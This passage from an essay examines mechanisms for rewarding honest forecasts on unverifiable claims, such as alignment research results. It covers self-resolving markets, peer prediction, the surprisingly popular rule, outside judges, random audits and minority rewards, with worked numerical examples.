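The organiser can recover some of the lost meaning by adding contracts, for example on larger models, on naturally occurring faults, or on whether the method's description of a model predicts how that model behaves in new situations. But someone still has to decide what the results imply about soundness. If the original contract trades at $0.80, and a method has a 60 per cent chance of being sound if it passes and a 20 per cent chance if it fails, its overall chance of being sound is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 52 per cent. Researchers who wrongly put the chance after a pass at 95 per cent would get 80 per cent instead. Their mistake is in how they interpret the test, so it doesn't make the price less accurate.

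Some claims can't go into a contract because nobody could collect the payout if they came true. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks an adviser for its risk of bankruptcy and pays her at the end of the quarter. She gets paid only if the firm survives, so she does best to report a risk of zero. Similarly, a reward that arrives after a global catastrophe means little to the experts asked to predict it. For a claim that AI will cause such a catastrophe, an organiser would have to use contracts on smaller warning signs, which would lose still more of the claim's original meaning.

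### Paying traders according to a later report

Where no decisive experiment exists, researchers have looked for ways to pay people for honest answers without knowing the correct ones. Peer prediction methods do this by comparing people's reports with one another.

The crudest payout rule rewards people for agreeing with each other. Lehmann describes a computer game from 2004 in which two players see the same picture and score if they type the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that her partner will, does better to type "lynx". Because the game rewards guessing the common answer, it discards the knowledge that a minority of experts would contribute.

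Srinivasan and colleagues tried to remove this problem by comparing each trader with someone better informed. In their design, traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and then report a probability. After each report, there is a small fixed chance that the market ends. The last report serves as the reference because the trader who made it had seen all the others. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and each earlier trader's payment depends on how far she moved the market towards the reference.

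If *q* is her report, *q*′ is the report before hers and *r* is the reference, then

payment = *r* · ln(*q* / *q*′) + (1 − *r*) · ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*′))

For example, if the market stands at 0.50 and the final report turns out to be 0.80, a trader who reports 0.70 earns 0.17 units. She would lose 0.34 by reporting 0.30 and earn nothing by repeating 0.50.

Paying the last few traders a flat fee prevents a kind of cheating. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market starts at 50 per cent and the first trader's evidence will move her to either 49 or 99 per cent. She gets the weak evidence, but the only person after her knows almost nothing and will believe whatever she reports. If she were paid only for how well her report matched the next one, an honest 49 per cent would score −0.693 and a false 99 per cent would score a much better −0.055. Lying no longer raises her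 payment when enough later traders bring evidence of their own, because together they outweigh her report.

The proof that traders profit by reporting honestly rests on five assumptions. Traders are rational and care only about expected profit. They start from the same prior probabilities, and all of them know this. Different pieces of evidence lead to different beliefs, so a later trader can work out from a report what evidence lies behind it. Each trader's evidence is informative to at least some minimum degree but never close to conclusive. The traders' evidence is independent given the truth, so someone who already knew whether the claim was true could learn nothing about one trader's evidence from another's.

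Under these assumptions, and with enough traders between each report and the reference, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that a trader who expects the others to be honest earns the most by being honest too. Other equilibria exist, including one in which everyone repeats the same number, but in that one traders after the first earn nothing.

"Enough traders" can mean a large number. Suppose each trader's evidence points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. By the paper's formula, 45 later traders are enough to ensure that nobody can expect to pull the final report more than one percentage point away from her own honest belief. If the evidence is right only 60 per cent of the time, as it might be in a young field, the number rises to 149. The LessWrong markets that Accrue lists had a median of eight traders.

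A shared mistake breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose ten traders each have favourable evidence of a kind that is right 70 per cent of the time. If their evidence is independent, they should move the market from 50 per cent to 99.98 per cent. If it all comes from the same benchmark, it counts as one piece of evidence, and they should stop at 70 per cent. When nobody realises this, the last trader still reports about 99.98 per cent, and everyone who raised the estimate profits. A trader who spots the problem and reports 70 per cent loses money, because she has moved the market away from the reference.

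Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the proof that traders will report honestly in ordinary markets also requires independent evidence. But an ordinary market ends with an outcome that can show everyone was wrong, while a self-resolving market pays honest people even when they are all wrong together.

### Experiments with markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues called for tests of their design but did not run any. The available experiments used a cruder market that pays traders based on its own closing price. The obvious worry is that traders in such a market will spend their effort guessing what average opinion expects average opinion to be, as the economist John Maynard Keynes said of stock markets.

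Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had a more hopeful idea, which they called the face-value hypothesis. Traders in a self-resolving market need to coordinate on something, and the question is the only thing they can all be sure they share. They will therefore answer it as asked, expecting others to do the same.

To test this, they recruited six people to estimate the share of black balls in a virtual urn. In each of ten rounds, they randomly assigned three people to an ordinary market, which paid on the true share, and three to a market that paid on its own closing price. Both groups saw the same five random draws from the urn. The markets closed at an unpredictable time so nobody could set the closing price with a large last-second bet.

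The self-resolving markets missed the true share of black balls by about 11 percentage points on average, and the ordinary markets by about 18. Nearly all of this difference came from one round, in which 28 per cent of the balls in the urn were black. The ordinary market closed at 72 per cent and the self-resolving market at 24. One participant said afterwards that it wasn't clear what to do in the self-resolving markets except follow the draws and assume that others were doing the same.

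Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledged that 20 markets were too few for statistical conclusions and that their instructions may have nudged people to take the question at face value. In a further experiment, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020, *Self-resolving Information Markets: A Comparative Study*) found the two kinds of market practically equal in average accuracy.

These results suggest that people don't automatically stop trying to answer the question when their payout depends only on the market price. But every draw came from the right urn. To test for a shared blind spot, an experimenter could secretly take all the draws from a different urn. Both markets would then close at the wrong price, but only traders in the ordinary market would lose money and discover the error, because the self-resolving market would still pay out on its own price.

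The experiments also left out manipulation. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a blog post about the newer design, points out that traders have no reliable reward for correcting a manipulated price when the market pays out based on its own price, whereas in an ordinary market they can wait for the outcome.

The organisers of a replication market may also have to pay out on final prices if the replications finish late. Even if those prices later proved accurate, that would be weak evidence for self-resolving markets, because people who traded expecting the replications to settle their bets would have had the usual reason to study the papers.

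A payout that doesn't depend on an outside event is right for some purposes. Slamka, Jank and Skiera (2012), in *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation*, describe using such payouts in preference markets, where the organiser wants to know people's preferences.

Evidence on related methods has a similar limitation. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Those rewarded for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record, were more accurate than those who received no reward for accuracy. But the superforecasters' own rewards depended on what happened, so the experiment was still indirectly tied to the truth, unlike a self-resolving market.

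### Comparing answers with expectations

In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method that can favour a minority answer. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. People earn more when their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and also when their predictions are accurate.

The surprisingly popular rule uses the same two questions to select the answer that is more common than people expected. Suppose 65 per cent of a panel say a claim is true, but the panelists on average expected 75 per cent to say so. Then 35 per cent said it was false, against an expected 25 per cent, so the rule selects "false" even though most of the panel said "true".

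In the truth serum, the part of the score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. Ignoring that Prelec uses a geometric average for the predictions, a "yes" scores ln(0.65 / 0.75), or −0.14, and a "no" scores ln(0.35 / 0.25), or 0.34. Honesty is supposed to raise a person's expected score because her own view is some evidence of what others think, so she should expect her answer to be more common than people who disagree with her expect it to be.

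When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes because it is a large, famous city. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know why others will get it wrong, so they expect many "yes" answers. People who say yes have no such reason to expect disagreement. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) tested the rule on questions with known answers, including state capitals, and found that it made fewer errors than majority voting.

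The rule's answer depends on what the minority expects. In the panel above, the 65 per cent who said "yes" might have expected 82 per cent to agree with them, while the 35 per cent who said "no" expected 62 per cent to say "yes". The average expectation is then 75 per cent. If the dissenters were just as right about the claim but didn't know they were a minority, they might expect only 20 per cent to say "yes". The average expectation would fall to about 60 per cent, below the actual 65, so "yes" would be surprisingly popular and the rule would select the wrong answer. With these numbers, the rule selects the right answer only if the dissenters expect at least a third of the panel to say "yes".

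The rule cannot correct an error that nobody on the panel sees. If everyone says "yes" and expects 98 per cent to do so, "yes" is surprisingly popular by two points. The rule can also overturn a correct consensus. If 3 per cent of a panel hold an eccentric view and the panel expected only 1 per cent to hold it, the eccentric view wins. In the theory behind the rule, an unexpectedly common answer is a sign of better information, but in a field of competing schools it might just mean that people have underestimated how many colleagues belong to another school.

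This makes the rule more useful for finding claims to investigate than for settling bets. A panel of alignment researchers could answer both questions about a hundred claims, and someone could look for the reasons behind every answer that was more common than the panel predicted. If contracts paid on the rule's choice, a panelist who held "no" contracts could predict that almost everyone would say "yes" to make "no" look surprisingly popular. The truth serum would penalise her for a bad prediction, but her profit on the contracts might exceed the penalty.

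Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding honest answers to questions that nobody can check, and found limited and generally weak evidence that they improve honesty. He could not yet recommend them for use in science, policy or business. The main obstacle was complexity, because people can't respond to an incentive if they don't understand how their answers affect their rewards. An organiser could ask alignment researchers to answer honestly, but would then be relying on their goodwill rather than on the mechanism.

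### Judges from outside the field

People from another discipline may not share a field's assumptions. Hanson's historians would be such outsiders, separated from the dispute by time. A market on alignment research could instead use statisticians, philosophers or security engineers as judges today.

Outsiders usually know less, and an organiser has to weigh this against their independence. Suppose a field's own experts accept 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones on most questions, but 95 per cent of the false claims that depend on a shared mistake. Outsiders accept 65 per cent of true claims and 45 per cent of false ones on all questions. The table gives, for each panel, the probability that a claim it accepts is true, if the claim had an even chance of being true beforehand.

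| Kind of claim | Accepted by the field's experts | Accepted by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 59% |
| Depends on the shared mistake | 49% | 59% |

Having outsiders judge every claim would throw away a lot of knowledge. They help only with claims that depend on the mistake, and nobody knows which claims those are. Hanson's idea of comparing prices under different judges would at least identify claims worth a closer look.

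There is little direct evidence on how outsiders would do. In the study of COVID-19 preprints, undergraduates did about as well as more experienced researchers, but they were forecasting test results and were scored against those results. Karger and colleagues' use of superforecasters shows that people can respond sensibly to a reference group of skilled generalists, but it doesn't show that the generalists would be right about a question with no known answer.

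Outsiders may also repeat the field's mistake. If a panel of physicists had been asked in 1980 whether stomach acid causes ulcers, they would presumably have read the medical literature, which said that it does. The best outsiders would check the raw evidence themselves, but for technical work on AI models that could take months of paid time.

Choosing the panel is also difficult. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams discuss a proposal to settle long-term markets by the prices in a separate market of experts. They object that this requires knowing who the experts are, when one attraction of a market is that informed people reveal themselves by trading. An organiser who picks outsiders must similarly know whose judgment is good enough and different enough.

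### Random audits

An organiser could apply Hanson's idea of random selection to other costly investigations, such as a full technical audit. Lehmann notes that a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts of an outcome that will become known still does so if the outcome only might become known. For example, if someone may replicate at least one of ten studies and forecasters can't tell which, they have a reason to be honest about all ten.

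Auditing claims at random saves money but requires larger stakes. If an audit costs $300,000 and one claim in 50 is selected, the average cost is $6,000 per claim. A trader who wants an expected profit of $500 for studying a claim must stand to make $25,000 if the audit happens, because 49 times out of 50 she only gets her money back. The incentive also works as described only for people who don't mind risk, and many researchers would prefer a smaller, surer payment.

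SCORE came close to running such a system, because replications could check only about one in 80 of its human forecasts. Those forecasts were still moderately accurate, so people will make some effort even when a test is unlikely.

An audit can expose a shared mistake if the auditors repeat an experiment with better controls or test a method on models its developers never saw, because the result can surprise everyone. Five more specialists rereading the argument at length would probably repeat the mistake, at greater expense. If auditors return "inconclusive" whenever a claim concerns systems that don't exist yet, contracts on those claims will end in refunds, as Hanson's do when no consensus forms.

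### Paying people who are right when most are wrong

Mann and Helbing (2017) proposed rewarding only people who are right when most of their group is wrong. In their mathematical model, a group predicts a yes-or-no outcome by majority vote. Many factors determine the outcome, and each member follows only one. Under market-like rewards, members crowd onto the same few factors, and the group loses the information in the rest. Under the proposed rule, members spread out over the factors, and the group predicts much better.

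This is relevant to young fields, where shared training may lead people to look at the same evidence. But the evidence for it comes from a model in which members learn the true outcome after each vote. The proposal is a way to divide a reward once somebody knows who was right, so it needs a separate way to find that out. If a majority vote of the same group decided what was right, nobody could be judged right when most were judged wrong, so nobody would be paid.

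A minority reward combined with experiments or audits would pay well for finding a mistake others had missed, as an ordinary market already does to some extent. But the reward would make individual answers harder to interpret. Someone who thinks a claim is 90 per cent likely to be true, and expects most others to say "true", earns nothing by agreeing with them. She does best to say "false", even though she sees only a one in ten chance of being right, so a funder could no longer take her answer as her opinion.

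### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What settles the payout | What it assumes | Does it survive a shared blind spot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts on experiments | A test fixed in advance | The test captures what matters in the claim | Yes, unless the mistake concerns what the test means |
| Self-resolving market | A later trader's report | Traders' evidence is independent given the truth | No |
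| Surprisingly popular rule | Answers compared with predicted answers | A minority knows better and expects the majority to disagree | Only if such a minority exists |
| Outside judges | A panel from other fields | The panel is competent and has different biases | Sometimes, if the panel doesn't rely on the field's own account |
| Random audits | A costly investigation of a few claims | An investigation could settle any claim in the pool | Yes, if the audit collects evidence that the mistake doesn't affect |
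| Minority rewards | Another method must supply the answer | Someone eventually learns who was right | Only if that other method does |

An organiser can also combine a self-resolving market with random audits. Suppose the market is heading for a final report of 90 per cent in favour of a claim, and one trader is 90 per cent sure the claim is false. A contract against it costs her 10 cents and will pay 10 cents at the close, so she has no reason to buy. If the organiser adds a one-in-50 chance of an audit that would reveal the truth, the contract is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 90, or 11.6 cents, to her. That is an expected gain of 16 per cent on her stake, even though she expects the rest of the field to keep disagreeing with her.
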